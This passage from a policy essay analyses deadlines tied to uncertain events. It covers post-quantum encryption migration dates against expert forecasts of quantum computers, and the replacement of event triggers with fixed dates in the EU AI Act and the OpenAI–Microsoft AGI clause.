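The duty would never begin before the event, because the date by which the event has a 25% chance of happening, counted from today, is always in the future. A medicine's expiry date doesn't have this problem, because the medicine's measured potency keeps falling towards a fixed specification, whichever day the chemist does the calculation.

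One solution is to stop recalculating at a set point, as the Dutch government does five years before each pension age applies. Another is to begin work once the recalculated date is no further away than the time needed to comply. In this example, the 25% date is four years away on 1 January 2027, so work begins that day if compliance takes four years. If it takes three years and the panel updates its forecast every January, work begins in January 2031. If it takes two years, the 25% date never comes close enough to start work. The choice of 25% assumed that being late is three times as bad as being early, and on that assumption it is better to wait for news of the event. A legislature that finds this unacceptable probably thinks the ratio is higher and should choose a lower percentage.

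## The deadlines for replacing encryption that quantum computers could break

Governments have mostly set fixed calendar dates for replacing their encryption, even though forecasts of the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) have shifted quickly since 2024. The US government alone has used 2030, 2031 and 2035. Experts have published probabilities for when the first CRQC will arrive, so anyone can estimate the risk a government accepts by choosing each date.

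### What a quantum computer would break

Public-key cryptography has two main uses. Key establishment lets two computers that have never been in contact agree on a secret key over an open line. A digital signature lets others check who sent a message. Most systems use RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, or elliptic curves, which rely on a related problem. A large enough quantum computer could break both with Shor's algorithm, published in 1994. The replacements, called post-quantum cryptography, run on ordinary computers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its first standards for them in August 2024.

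An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it once a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists, a threat security engineers call "harvest now, decrypt later". If a hospital sends a medical record in 2027 that must stay secret until 2047, a CRQC built at any time in those twenty years could expose it. Replacing the hospital's encryption in 2028 would protect only later traffic. Signatures don't face this threat, because a forger can't fake one until the machine exists.

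### The Global Risk Institute survey

The Global Risk Institute, a Canadian research organisation, has surveyed quantum experts since 2019. It asks how likely it is that, within various periods, someone will build a quantum computer able to factor a 2048-bit RSA number in under 24 hours. Mosca and Piani's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* is the latest edition, published in March 2026. The 26 experts surveyed put the likelihood at 28–49% within 10 years and 51–70% within 15.

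Each figure is a range because the experts chose from bands of probability. The middle answer, "neither likely nor unlikely", covers everything from 30% to 70%. The lower figure counts an expert who chose it as 30% and the upper figure counts the same expert as 70%. In a review that is also titled *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Ivezic (2026) gives enough detail to reconstruct the ten-year result:

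| Answer for the next 10 years | Experts | Counted in the lower figure as | Counted in the upper figure as |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 7 | 0–1% | up to 5% |
| 5–30% | 6 | 5% | 30% |
| 30–70% | 7 | 30% | 70% |
| 70–95% | 4 | 70% | 95% |
| 95–99% | 1 | 95% | 99% |
| Over 99% | 1 | 99% | 100% |
| Average | 26 | about 28% | about 49% |

The 21-point range comes from the answer options, and the experts disagree by far more than that. Seven think a CRQC within ten years is very unlikely, while six give it more than a 70% chance.

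The usual names for the two figures are confusing. *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) calls the upper one "optimistic" and the lower one "pessimistic". The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein objected to these labels on a NIST mailing list, in *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"* (2025), because a late arrival is pessimistic for people who build quantum computers but optimistic for security. The terms "lower" and "upper" avoid this confusion.

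Most of the deadlines are now less than ten years away, so the five-year figure matters. The 2024 edition put it at about 14% on the upper reading, up from 11% a year earlier. The institute's summary of the newer edition gives only the 10- and 15-year figures. Shaw (2026), in *Cost of Delay for Post-Quantum Migration*, fitted one curve to the two lower figures and another to the two upper ones. Extrapolating from these curves gives 8–22% within five years, a range that no expert provided.

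Mosca and his co-author on the survey both work for evolutionQ, a quantum-security company that Mosca co-founded, and such companies gain business when clients think the threat is near. The probabilities come from the experts, who include Peter Shor, but Mosca and his co-author run the survey and interpret the answers. Ivezic, who also runs a consulting firm in this field and promotes his own way of tracking progress, criticises the survey for other reasons. The number of respondents has fallen from 37 in 2023 to 26. None is based in China, and few work for the companies that build quantum computers. The survey also covers only RSA, although quantum computers will probably break elliptic-curve cryptography first.

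It seems unlikely that a few people changing their answers could explain much of the latest rise in the upper ten-year reading, from 34% to 49%, though Ivezic suspects it could. If three of the 26 experts had each moved up one band, that reading would have risen by less than five points. A change in who responded could have had a larger effect.

Most of the 22 experts who commented on secret projects thought these could change the timeline by two years or more. If a secret project were two years ahead of the public ones that the fitted curves describe, the chance of a CRQC by the end of 2030 would rise from 8–22% to 15–33%.

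Other forecasts are similarly spread out. *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report* disputes a June 2025 estimate by Congress's auditors that a CRQC was 10 to 20 years away. A January 2025 study for Germany's cybersecurity agency forecast one within 16 years "with high probability". Grover, Haile and colleagues (2026), in *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies*, model several scenarios in which the risk to RSA passes 50% between 2030 and 2032. Grover, Haile and their colleagues all have ties to a company that sells quantum-resistant products, and their model depends on assumptions about how fast AI will speed up the work.

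### The official dates and the results that preceded them

In November 2024 NIST published a draft plan, IR 8547, for retiring the vulnerable algorithms. It proposed to deprecate (discourage the use of) them after 2030 and disallow them after 2035. In March 2026 Google announced that it aimed to finish its migration by 2029. Executive Order 14412 followed on 22 June 2026.

| Source of the date | What should happen | Date | Chance of a CRQC by then, on the fitted curves |
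| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | Finish replacing its own vulnerable encryption | 2029 | 6–17% by the end of the year |
| Executive order | Replace key establishment in important federal systems | End-2030 | 8–22% |
| Executive order | Replace signatures in the same systems | End-2031 | 12–28% |
| NIST draft | Stop using the vulnerable algorithms altogether | End-2035 | 28–49% |

The last column counts from the start of 2026. Even "2029" is ambiguous by a year. APNIC's *Don’t throw the (cryptographic) baby out with the bathwater* (2026) takes it to mean finishing before 2029, which would lower the risk to 3–11%.

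The White House's order, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), relies on guidance from the president's budget office to impose the 2030 and 2031 dates on agencies. It gave the office 90 days, until 20 September 2026, to issue that guidance. The dates cover high-value assets and high-impact systems but exclude national security systems. The order applies only as far as Congress funds it, and nobody can sue to enforce it.

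NIST proposed its dates when the leading estimate for breaking RSA-2048 was 20 million physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer. In May 2025 Craig Gidney of Google published a method that needs fewer than one million. He built on an algorithm by Chevignard, Fouque and Schrottenloher that uses only 1,730 logical qubits, which are error-corrected units each made of many physical qubits. According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), Google and the Ethereum Foundation later estimated that fewer than half a million physical qubits could break the elliptic curve that protects Bitcoin.

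Oratomic, a company that works with neutral atoms, then reported that as few as 10,000 physical qubits could break such curves, though more slowly. Another design, Pinnacle, could break RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits under aggressive assumptions. Hardware was improving too. Google's Willow processor kept a logical qubit stable for more than twice as long as its best physical qubit.

Nobody has carried out any of these attacks, and some depend on hardware that hasn't been built. But they help explain why 2035 began to look late. APNIC says many people had assumed a CRQC would be available in 2035, and reports that recent progress makes breaking RSA feasible within five years. The executive order doesn't cite a forecast or a technical result, so the order of events doesn't prove that the new estimates caused the earlier dates.

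The surveyed experts mentioned Gidney's work, but according to Ivezic, the Google, Oratomic and Pinnacle results appeared in the weeks after the survey closed. Someone who takes these results seriously should probably use the upper figures, or go somewhat higher.

### Why key establishment and signatures have different dates

The executive order sets different deadlines for key establishment and signatures without giving a reason. However, its introduction warns that adversaries may be collecting US data to decrypt later, which is a reason to replace key establishment first.

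Signatures are also harder to replace. Valsorda (2026), in *A Cryptography Engineer’s Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, explains that engineers designed today's protocols for small signatures, and post-quantum signatures are large. He had drafted an article recommending replacing key exchange at once and taking more time over signatures, but he abandoned it because finishing by 2029 instead of 2035 left too little time.

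The order's one-year gap between the two deadlines is too small to offset the danger from recorded traffic. If a signature system is replaced at the end of 2031, there is a 12–28% chance that a CRQC will exist before then. If data is sent under the old encryption at the end of 2030 and must stay secret for five more years, there is a 28–49% chance that a CRQC will exist before the data stops being sensitive. To make the two risks equal, agencies would have to stop using vulnerable key establishment at the end of 2026, five years before they stop using vulnerable signatures.

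Some signatures also need early replacement. A manufacturer may build a signature-checking key that can't be changed into a device that customers will use for ten years. If a CRQC arrives in the eighth year, an attacker could use it to forge software updates for the device. The device's remaining service life therefore affects the replacement deadline in the same way as the secrecy period of recorded data.

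The order calls for a proposed rule that would require federal contractors to comply with NIST's applicable post-quantum standards by the end of 2030. Some of those standards cover signatures, so on a literal reading a contractor might have to replace its signatures a year before the agency it works for does.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, the survey's co-author, has given a simple test for whether an organisation is already late:

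secrecy period + migration time > time until a CRQC

If the left side is larger, some data will still be sensitive when a CRQC arrives. Suppose a bank's data must stay secret for 10 years, its migration takes 7 years, and a CRQC arrives in 15 years. The first two numbers add up to 17, so the bank should have started migrating two years ago. Data it sends in the last two years of the migration, from year 5 to year 7, will still need to be secret in year 15, when an eavesdropper can read it.

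The test needs a single arrival time, which nobody has. With a timing distribution, F(t), the bank can calculate a risk instead:

risk for the last data sent = F(migration time + secrecy period)

On the survey's figures, a five-year migration and a five-year secrecy period give F(10), which is 28–49%. With a ten-year secrecy period, the risk is F(15), or 51–70%. The same formula gives the risk under each official deadline:

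| Secrecy period | Old encryption ends at end-2030 | Old encryption ends at end-2035 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8–22% | 28–49% |
| 5 years | 28–49% | 51–70% |
| 10 years | 51–70% | 71–84% |

The 28–49% and 51–70% figures come from the survey, and the rest come from Shaw's curves. These risks apply to data sent just before the deadline. Data sent earlier with the same secrecy period faces less risk because it stops being sensitive sooner.

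An organisation can also choose how much risk to accept and work backwards to a deadline. If it accepts a 10% chance of exposure, its last vulnerable data must stop being sensitive by September 2028 on the upper curve or July 2031 on the lower one. If its data must stay secret for five years, it should have stopped using the old encryption by September 2023 or July 2026, both of which have passed.

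Migration time is easy to underestimate because it depends on other people. *Quantum Horizon* estimates that Bitcoin's users could complete a migration between 2029 and 2031 if they began promptly in 2026, and treats 2035 as an early date for a CRQC. But the upper curve gives a 28% chance of a CRQC by the end of 2031, so Bitcoin's users might not finish in time even if they started promptly.

### The GAUGE audit of the 2035 deadline

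In the September preprint *GAUGE*, Gupta and Rana (2026) treat migration as an optimal-stopping problem, a decision about when to stop waiting. They argue that the best policy is to migrate once the probability of arrival crosses a threshold. If the arrival date were certain, this rule would reduce to Mosca's inequality. They conclude that any published deadline is "an implicit quantile statement", which is the idea behind implied risk tolerance.

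Gupta and Rana then apply this to NIST's 2035 date. They calculate an 18% chance of exposure for data that must stay secret for five years and an 83% chance for data that must stay secret for thirty. They therefore consider the deadline defensible for short-lived data but too late for long-lived data.

The 18% probability of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) arriving by about 2043 can't be right if the survey is the source. The survey gives 51–70% within 15 years, or by about the end of 2040, and the probability by 2043 must be at least as high. Shaw's curves give 64–79% by the end of 2043.

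Gupta and Rana cite the survey's 2019 edition "with later updates", but older data doesn't seem to explain the gap. The 2024 edition's lower reading already gave 19% within ten years, and according to Ivezic, the 2019 to 2021 editions gave higher estimates for the mid-2030s than the latest one. Gupta and Rana report reproducing both percentages exactly from their own data file, which shows their calculation is repeatable but not that the file matches the survey.

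Their horizon is also three years too late. They add a three-year migration period to 2035, although they assume that vulnerable encryption ends in 2035, after the migration. The last vulnerable data with a five-year secrecy period would therefore stop being sensitive at the end of 2040. This makes the calculation simpler, because the survey's own 15-year figure applies:

| Secrecy period | GAUGE | Corrected horizon | Risk on the survey's figures |
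| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 years | 18% by 2043 | End-2040 | 51–70% |
| 30 years | 83% by 2068 | End-2065 | No reliable figure |

Shaw's curves give a probability of about 99% within 30 years, but they extend 25 years beyond the last survey figure used to fit them. Curves of this type also always approach 100%, because they assign no probability to the event never happening. The true figure could easily be 83% or lower.

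Gupta and Rana's general point still holds after these corrections. Under any forecast in which a CRQC could arrive after the deadline, a single deadline leaves data at more risk the longer it must stay secret. But their defence of 2035 for short-lived data is weak. On the survey's figures, data that is sent just before that deadline and must stay secret for only five years is more likely than not to be exposed to a CRQC while it is still sensitive.

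### The cost of another year's delay

The quantile rule derived earlier assumes that a late start does no harm until the event happens. With recorded traffic, each year of delay adds data that nobody can protect afterwards. Shaw therefore calculates what a further year of delay costs. Without discounting, and without the chance that an ordinary thief steals the data first, his formula is:

cost of a year's delay = value of the year's new data × share that an eavesdropper can record × F(secrecy period)

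Suppose a company would lose €10 million if a year's new data leaked. The data must stay secret for ten years, and an eavesdropper can record half of it. The expected cost of delaying migration by a year is €10 million × 0.5 × 28–49%, or €1.4–2.5 million. If the delay saves €1 million, the company should migrate now on either reading of the survey. If it saves €2 million, whether to migrate now depends on which reading is better.

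Shaw applied the full method to four public software systems. In a national identity platform, registration data sent from enrolment centres moved from sixth to first on the list of things to protect. A year's delay cost about $801,000 from the quantum threat, compared with $10,000 from ordinary attacks, largely because the data had to stay secret for 50 years. In a demonstration web shop, ordinary attacks cost more than the quantum threat for every kind of data.

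The uncertain arrival date explained only 3–17% of the uncertainty in the quantum costs. The value of the data and how much new data the systems produced each year explained 73–91%. Shaw based assumptions about these inputs on public documents rather than asking the organisations that run the systems, so the percentages are only illustrative. Still, a company that is postponing migration until the forecasts improve could probably learn more by finding out what data it holds and how long that data must stay secret.

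### A bet against early arrival

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the Go programming language, thinks even a small chance of a CRQC justifies migrating now. He says he doesn't understand all the physics and relies on experts, including the Google engineers who set the 2029 target. He asks whether anyone can be sure that there will be no CRQC in 2030, and doesn't see how a non-expert who has read the experts' warnings could put the chance of one below 1%. He would want to migrate even if the most likely outcome were no CRQC in his lifetime, because users expect much better than even odds of being secure.

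Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, has bet against a CRQC arriving early. His bet can be consistent with Valsorda's position because a bet and a deadline use different thresholds. A €1,000 bet at even odds that no CRQC will exist by the end of 2030 has a positive expected profit if the probability of one is below 50%. On the fitted estimate of 8–22%, the expected profit is between about €560 and €830. The same person can sensibly work on replacing RSA, because even an 8% risk is far too high for a system that protects millions of people.

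A sceptic would have to bet at very different odds to contradict Valsorda. Someone who thinks the chance of a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) by 2030 is below 1% should be willing to risk €99 to win €1 by betting against it. A sceptic who refuses that bet may still be right that 2030 is too early, but has given no reason to delay the migration.

Valsorda's argument also has a gap, because a 1% risk justifies a precaution only if the burden of the precaution is small compared with the harm. His own recommendations show that moving quickly has drawbacks. A cautious engineer might combine an old algorithm with a new one, so that an attacker has to break both. Gupta and Rana illustrate the benefit for key exchange by assuming that the new algorithm has a 3% risk of failing within five years and the old one has a 5% risk. If the two risks are independent, the chance that both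 fail is 0.15%. The combination adds only 2,336 bytes to each connection.

For signatures, Valsorda now advises moving directly to the new algorithm, ML-DSA, rather than using such combinations, because agreeing on how to build them would take too long. He is confident in ML-DSA's mathematics, again on the advice of experts, and he may be right. But if someone broke ML-DSA with an ordinary computer before the first CRQC arrived, organisations that had followed his advice would be less secure than those still using RSA.

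## Event triggers and long-stop dates in the EU AI Act and the OpenAI–Microsoft contract

Organisations have to replace their encryption before the first cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC) exists, but many other rules can safely take effect after the event they depend on. For example, a licence can end when a technology arrives, and a duty can begin once firms have the standards they need to comply. The drafter of such a rule doesn't have to forecast the event, but someone has to determine that it has happened, and the drafter has to decide what follows if nobody does. The European Commission proposed such a rule for high-risk AI systems, and OpenAI and Microsoft had one in their contract, but fixed dates replaced both in 2026.

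### The hybrid rule

A hybrid rule combines an event trigger with a long-stop date. The consequence follows on whichever date comes first:

start = the earlier of (date of the finding + notice period) and the long-stop date

Suppose a safety duty starts one year after a public body finds that the event has happened, or at the end of 2031 at the latest. If the body makes its finding in mid-2028, the duty starts in mid-2029. If it makes the finding in March 2031, a full year's notice would run past the long-stop date, so the duty starts at the end of 2031 and firms get only nine months' notice. If the event never happens, the duty still starts at the end of 2031.

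The finding therefore changes the start date only if it comes before the end of 2030. Under the example distribution, the event has a 25% chance of happening by then. In the other 75% of cases, the duty starts on the long-stop date, even if the body would notice the event on the day it happened. Other combinations give these shares:

| Long-stop date | No notice | One year's notice | Two years' notice |
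| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| End-2031 | 69% | 75% | 83% |
| End-2034 | 50% | 56% | 63% |
| End-2040 | 30% | 33% | 37% |

The time needed to detect and confirm the event has the same effect as notice. If the body takes a year to make its finding and firms then get a year's notice, the last column applies.

A hybrid rule can still be much better than a fixed date. With a fixed date of end-2031, people would go unprotected after the event for 0.73 years on average, counting outcomes in which the event comes after that date or never as zero. With the hybrid rule and immediate detection, the average is 0.28 years. The hybrid rule doesn't add years of early compliance for firms, because a correct finding never starts the duty before the event.

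### How late the long-stop date should be

The quantile rule needs a small change for a hybrid rule. As before, a is the cost of each year the duty runs before the event, and b is the cost of each year after the event without it. Postponing the long-stop date L by a day saves a day's worth of a if the event hasn't happened. It adds a day's worth of b only if the event has happened and the duty still hasn't started. That can be because the notice period n is still running or because nobody made the finding. If q is the chance that nobody ever makes it, and a finding otherwise comes at once, the saving and the cost are equal when:

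a × (1 − F(L)) = b × [(1 − q) × (F(L) − F(L − n)) + q × F(L)]

With one year's notice and b = 3a, the example distribution gives these dates:

| Chance that nobody ever makes the finding | Best long-stop date |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | End-2030 |
| 50% | October 2032 |
| 20% | March 2037 |
| 0% | None by 2050 |

The top row is the ordinary quantile rule, because an event trigger that never works leaves only the fixed date. At the other extreme, people go unprotected for one year at most, a loss of 3a, while a duty that starts before the event could bring a loss of a every year for decades. A long-stop date therefore mainly protects against a finding that never comes, so drafters who trust whoever makes the finding can set it late. If drafters set it as early as they would have set a fixed date, they either expect the finding to fail or want to spare firms long uncertainty.

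### Who finds the event

An AI company may reach a capability months before any outsider can test for it, so a public body may learn of the event late. The body may also announce an event that hasn't happened. Suppose a panel always recognises the real event at once but, in each year before it, has a 3% chance of wrongly finding that it has happened. Under the example distribution, about 30% of the panel's findings up to the end of 2030 would be false, because the real event has only a 5% to 7.5% chance of coming in each of those years.

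False findings matter less when the consequence is easy to reverse. Two companies can put disputed payments into an escrow account until a panel decides, and return them if the panel made a mistake. A company can't take back trade secrets it has already shared or recover what it spent on complying too soon.

Incentives affect both kinds of error. Someone who gains from a finding will look hard for the event but may declare it too early. Someone who loses from it has a reason to avoid looking, insist on a stricter definition or ask for more tests. A contract can let the side that gains declare the event and have a neutral panel check the declaration. Company safety frameworks with capability thresholds usually do the opposite, because the company that tests the model also loses if it finds that the model has crossed a threshold.

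Drafters also have to decide what happens while the finder deliberates. If payments continue until a panel confirms the event, the recipient benefits from delay. If payments stop as soon as one side declares the event, that side can stop them with a weak claim. A deadline for the panel's decision limits both problems, as long as the contract also covers a missed deadline. Statutory findings can take even longer because firms may challenge them in court.

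### The finding that the Commission proposed

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a hybrid rule for when the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems would begin to apply. The triggering event was the readiness of technical standards and other compliance support, not an AI capability. A standards body can finish its work whether or not the technology advances, and anyone can check whether a standard has appeared in the EU's Official Journal.

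The Act divides high-risk systems into two groups, called here listed uses and regulated products. Listed uses include recruitment. Regulated products are those that contain AI and already fall under EU product-safety law, such as medical devices.

| | Listed uses | Regulated products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original start of the duties | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Proposed notice after the Commission's finding | 6 months | 12 months |
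| Proposed long-stop date | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Last day on which a finding could affect the start | 2 June 2027 | 2 August 2027 |
| Start in the adopted regulation | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Commission wanted this flexibility to be temporary, so it added dates on which the duties would start in any case.

This event was less clear than the publication of a standard, however, because the Commission would have had to decide whether adequate support was available. That support could include standards, common specifications and the Commission's own guidelines, so the Commission would have been judging some of its own work. If a standard was late, the Commission could have published guidelines, called them adequate and started the clock, or it could have waited for the standard under pressure from firms that wanted more time.

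In the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus VII (part on AI)* (2025), a discussion paper dated 10 December, the Danish Presidency asked member states whether to back the Commission's mechanism as proposed or give themselves and the AI Board, on which they sit, a stronger role in judging the support. They could also choose a timeline that didn't depend on the support, or propose something else.

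### Why the legislators kept only the dates

By February 2026 the Council's Presidency, which had passed to Cyprus, was circulating a compromise text that replaced the European Commission's finding with definitive deadlines. In written comments, Ireland called fixed and predictable extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported definitive deadlines, but wanted guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before the duties began. It objected that the compromise text postponed the Commission's guidance along with the duties.

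Finland argued that negotiating new prohibitions would push the proposal's adoption closer to 2 August 2026, when the duties for listed uses were still due to begin. It wanted firms and public bodies to know the requirements well before then. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force three days later, six days before the old duties would have begun.

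In their joint recital on the new dates, Parliament and the Council justify the postponement by the cost of keeping the old date, but they don't discuss the abandoned finding. They ask the European Commission to have its support ready "in due time", for legal certainty and to avoid further delays. Ireland's and Denmark's comments are better evidence of why governments preferred fixed dates, though they come from only two of the 27 member states.

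The legislators also set deadlines for the Commission. It must publish guidelines on overlaps between the AI Act and product-safety law by 1 August 2027, a year before the duties for regulated products begin. Its guidance on how providers should monitor systems after sale is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before the duties for listed uses begin. Denmark had asked for twice as long for guidance on the high-risk requirements.

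Dropping the finding could delay the duties but not bring them forward, because the legislators kept the latest dates the Commission had proposed. If the mechanism had entered into force on 27 July 2026 and the Commission had made its finding that day, the duties would have started on 27 January 2027 for listed uses and on 27 July 2027 for regulated products. The public therefore lost at most about ten months of protection for listed uses and about a year for regulated products, and probably much less because the standards were already late.

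In return, firms gained a guaranteed notice period. For listed uses, they learned in July 2026 that they had sixteen months. Under the Commission's proposal, they might have had only six months from a finding whose date they couldn't plan for. For a firm that needs a year to document and test its system, the longer notice could matter more than the total time.

Under the fixed dates, firms will have to comply without the standards if they aren't ready by December 2027, as they would have under the proposed long-stop date. Firms may also hope for another postponement, since the legislature has already moved the date once. A firm that prepares on time therefore risks spending money before its competitors do.

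A later start date can also reduce protection for years after the delay ends, because it gives firms more time to introduce high-risk systems that are exempt from the duties. A system on the market before the start date is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, and so are new units of the same model. Systems for public authorities, however, must comply by August 2030.

The legislators could have kept both the earlier start and most of the predictability. For example, they could have named two possible dates for listed uses, 1 September and 2 December 2027, and required the Commission to decide by 1 January 2027 whether the support was ready. Firms would have known both possible dates from the beginning and had at least eight months' notice.

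### The AGI clause before October 2025

OpenAI and Microsoft chose an event that was much harder to verify: OpenAI reaching AGI. Their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*. Hayden Field explains in The Verge's *Microsoft and OpenAI’s famed AGI agreement is dead* that Microsoft would have lost its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI.

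This definition is open to dispute. A system might outperform the average worker but not the best ones, or outperform people in tests but not in a real office. "Most" work could mean most occupations, most working hours or most of the wages paid. Two honest experts could therefore date the same event years apart, and OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to gain or lose a great deal of money depending on the answer.

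In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traces how the companies changed their test for AGI. Under a 2023 agreement, which The Information reported a year later, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits to which its earliest investors were entitled, about $100 billion.

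The test was whether the systems had the ability to generate the profits, so someone would still have had to forecast what they could earn, even though a profit figure sounds easier to check than a comparison with human workers. The figure also had little to do with intelligence, since a very capable system might earn little if competitors had similar ones, and a much less capable one might earn $100 billion from advertising. The test made more sense as protection for Microsoft, which would have kept its licence until OpenAI's technology could earn enough to pay the company's investors in full.

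The contract also had an end date. In January 2025, Microsoft announced that its access to OpenAI's intellectual property, the revenue sharing and its exclusive right to host OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models) would continue for the duration of the contract, "through 2030" (Microsoft, 2025). Under this hybrid rule, Microsoft's right of access to the technology would end at AGI or at the end of the contract, whichever came first.

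### The expert panel

The companies renegotiated in October 2025, when OpenAI needed Microsoft's agreement to restructure as a for-profit company. OpenAI (2025) announced several rights with different end dates. Microsoft's licence to models and products would run through 2032 and include models developed after AGI. Its licence to research, meaning the confidential methods used to develop models, would end when a panel verified AGI or at the end of 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, with payments spread over a longer period than before. The announcement gave no final date for the revenue sharing.

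| Term | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2030, but lost if AGI came first | Through 2032, whatever happens | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's licence to research methods | Not listed separately | Until verified AGI or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments | Through 2030 | Until verified AGI | Through 2030, with a total cap |
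| Microsoft's exclusive right to host the API | Through 2030 | Until AGI | Ended |

The largest change was that Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products no longer depended on AGI, so Microsoft could build products on the models without risking losing access if AGI was declared. The payments, the research licence and the exclusive rights still depended on the event trigger.

OpenAI still had to make the declaration, and an independent panel of experts would then verify it. Since OpenAI stood to gain from ending the payments, it had little reason to overlook AGI. The main danger was a premature declaration, and a panel is a sensible protection against that. Microsoft had the opposite interest, weakened a little by its stake of about 27% in OpenAI. For each dollar that OpenAI no longer had to pay, Microsoft would lose a dollar of revenue but gain very roughly 27 cents in the value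 of its shares.

The companies published little about how the panel would work, and The Decoder's *Microsoft and OpenAI set their own rules for AGI* criticises them for not disclosing its members, its criteria or their definition of AGI. A related Decoder article objects that the companies with the most at stake were making the decision. That objection is only partly fair, because the companies had opposing interests in the revenue share and each had a reason to watch the other. Their secrecy was more of a problem for everyone else, including outside investors, who couldn't estimate when the payments would end without knowing what would count as AGI.

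Even OpenAI's leaders seemed to have little faith in the term "AGI". The Decoder points out that Altman had called it "not a super useful term" that August. He and OpenAI's chief scientist also planned to define the automated AI researcher they were aiming for only after achieving it. A loose definition can lead to an expensive lawsuit when a contract depends on it, though it does little harm to a research goal.

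### How the clause ended

On 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI, the process for determining it and the revenue share had not changed.

Two months later, the companies replaced the trigger. OpenAI (2026) announced on 27 April that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". The percentage stayed the same, but the total was capped at an undisclosed amount. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products kept the 2032 end date from the October agreement but became non-exclusive. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and OpenAI gained the right to sell all its products through any cloud provider.

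Willison and Field concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect. Field adds that OpenAI may now never have to announce that it has reached AGI. The announcement doesn't say what happened to the research licence, the one right that had both an AGI trigger and an end date.

The companies gave predictability and flexibility as their reasons for dropping the clause, in wording that Microsoft also published on its blog, and neither blamed the AGI definition. OpenAI was reportedly preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would probably have found it hard to value a company that had to share its revenue until an anonymous panel reached a verdict on AGI. But OpenAI also wanted to work with other cloud providers, and the companies may simply have dropped the clause as part of a larger bargain.

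### What the payments were worth

We can use the example distribution to price the change if "the event" stands for verified AGI. The distribution isn't a forecast of AGI, so the results illustrate the method and can't establish which company got the better deal. We count payments from January 2027 and, for now, treat each year of payments as worth the same.

If the payments end only when the event happens, the chance that they are still running at time t is 1 − F(t), the survival function. A year in which that chance averages 80% contributes 0.8 expected payment years. Adding up all the years gives the expected duration, which is the area under the survival function:

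expected payment years = ∫ (1 − F(t)) dt, from the start to the last possible payment date

| Period | Average chance that payments are still running | Length in years | Expected payment years | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2027–2028 | 95% | 2 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 2029–2030 | 82.5% | 2 | 1.65 | 3.55 |
| 2031–2034 | 62.5% | 4 | 2.50 | 6.05 |
| 2035–2040 | 40% | 6 | 2.40 | 8.45 |
| 2041–2050 | 25% | 10 | 2.50 | 10.95 |

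Payments that end at the event or at the end of 2030, whichever comes first, are therefore worth 3.55 years. Payments that end only at the event are worth 10.95 years if counted through 2050. The true figure is higher, because they have a 20% chance of continuing after that. Payments fixed through 2030 are worth exactly 4.0 years.

On this forecast, OpenAI's switch from an AGI trigger to a fixed date reduces the expected payments by almost two-thirds, from 10.95 years to 4.0. The average hides two very different outcomes:

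| When the event comes | Probability | Average payment years under the AGI trigger | Payment years under the fixed date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By end-2030 | 25% | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| Later or never | 75% | 13.9 | 4.0 |

Microsoft gains an average of 1.8 years of payments if the event comes early and loses an average of 9.9 years if it comes late or never. It gave up a long series of possible payments in exchange for certainty about the next four years.

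A different forecast can reverse the result. Forecaster A from the earlier example, who is sure that the event will come within four years, would expect only 2.0 payment years under the AGI trigger, so the fixed date doubles what Microsoft would expect to receive. Forecaster B, who spreads the probability over 40 years, would expect 16.8 payment years by the end of 2050. If Microsoft's managers agreed with A and OpenAI's agreed with B, each side could believe it had gained from the same change. Outsiders cannot infer either side's forecast from the deal, however, because it also changed the licence, the choice of cloud providers and the revenue share that Microsoft used to pay.

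The timing of the event matters more if payments grow, because an early event is most likely to end the later, larger ones. Suppose OpenAI's payments double every year, from €1 billion in 2027 to €8 billion in 2030, for a fixed total of €15 billion. If the event could end them early, the expected total would be about €12.6 billion, or 16% less. With equal annual payments, the reduction would be 11%.

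The cap benefits OpenAI if its revenue grows quickly. With the same doubling payments and a hypothetical cap of €10 billion, OpenAI would finish paying in May 2030, and Microsoft would receive €5 billion less than without the cap. Microsoft is protected against early AGI but, apart from what it earns as a shareholder, shares less in any commercial success AGI might bring.

By the same calculation, if the panel took a year to verify AGI, Microsoft would receive an average of 0.8 extra years of payments under the AGI trigger. With an end date of 2030 as well, it would receive only 0.2 extra years, because in most cases the payments would have ended in 2030 anyway. Under the fixed date, delay would bring no extra payments. Adding an end date, as the companies had done for the research licence, can therefore reduce the incentive to argue even if the contract keeps its event trigger.

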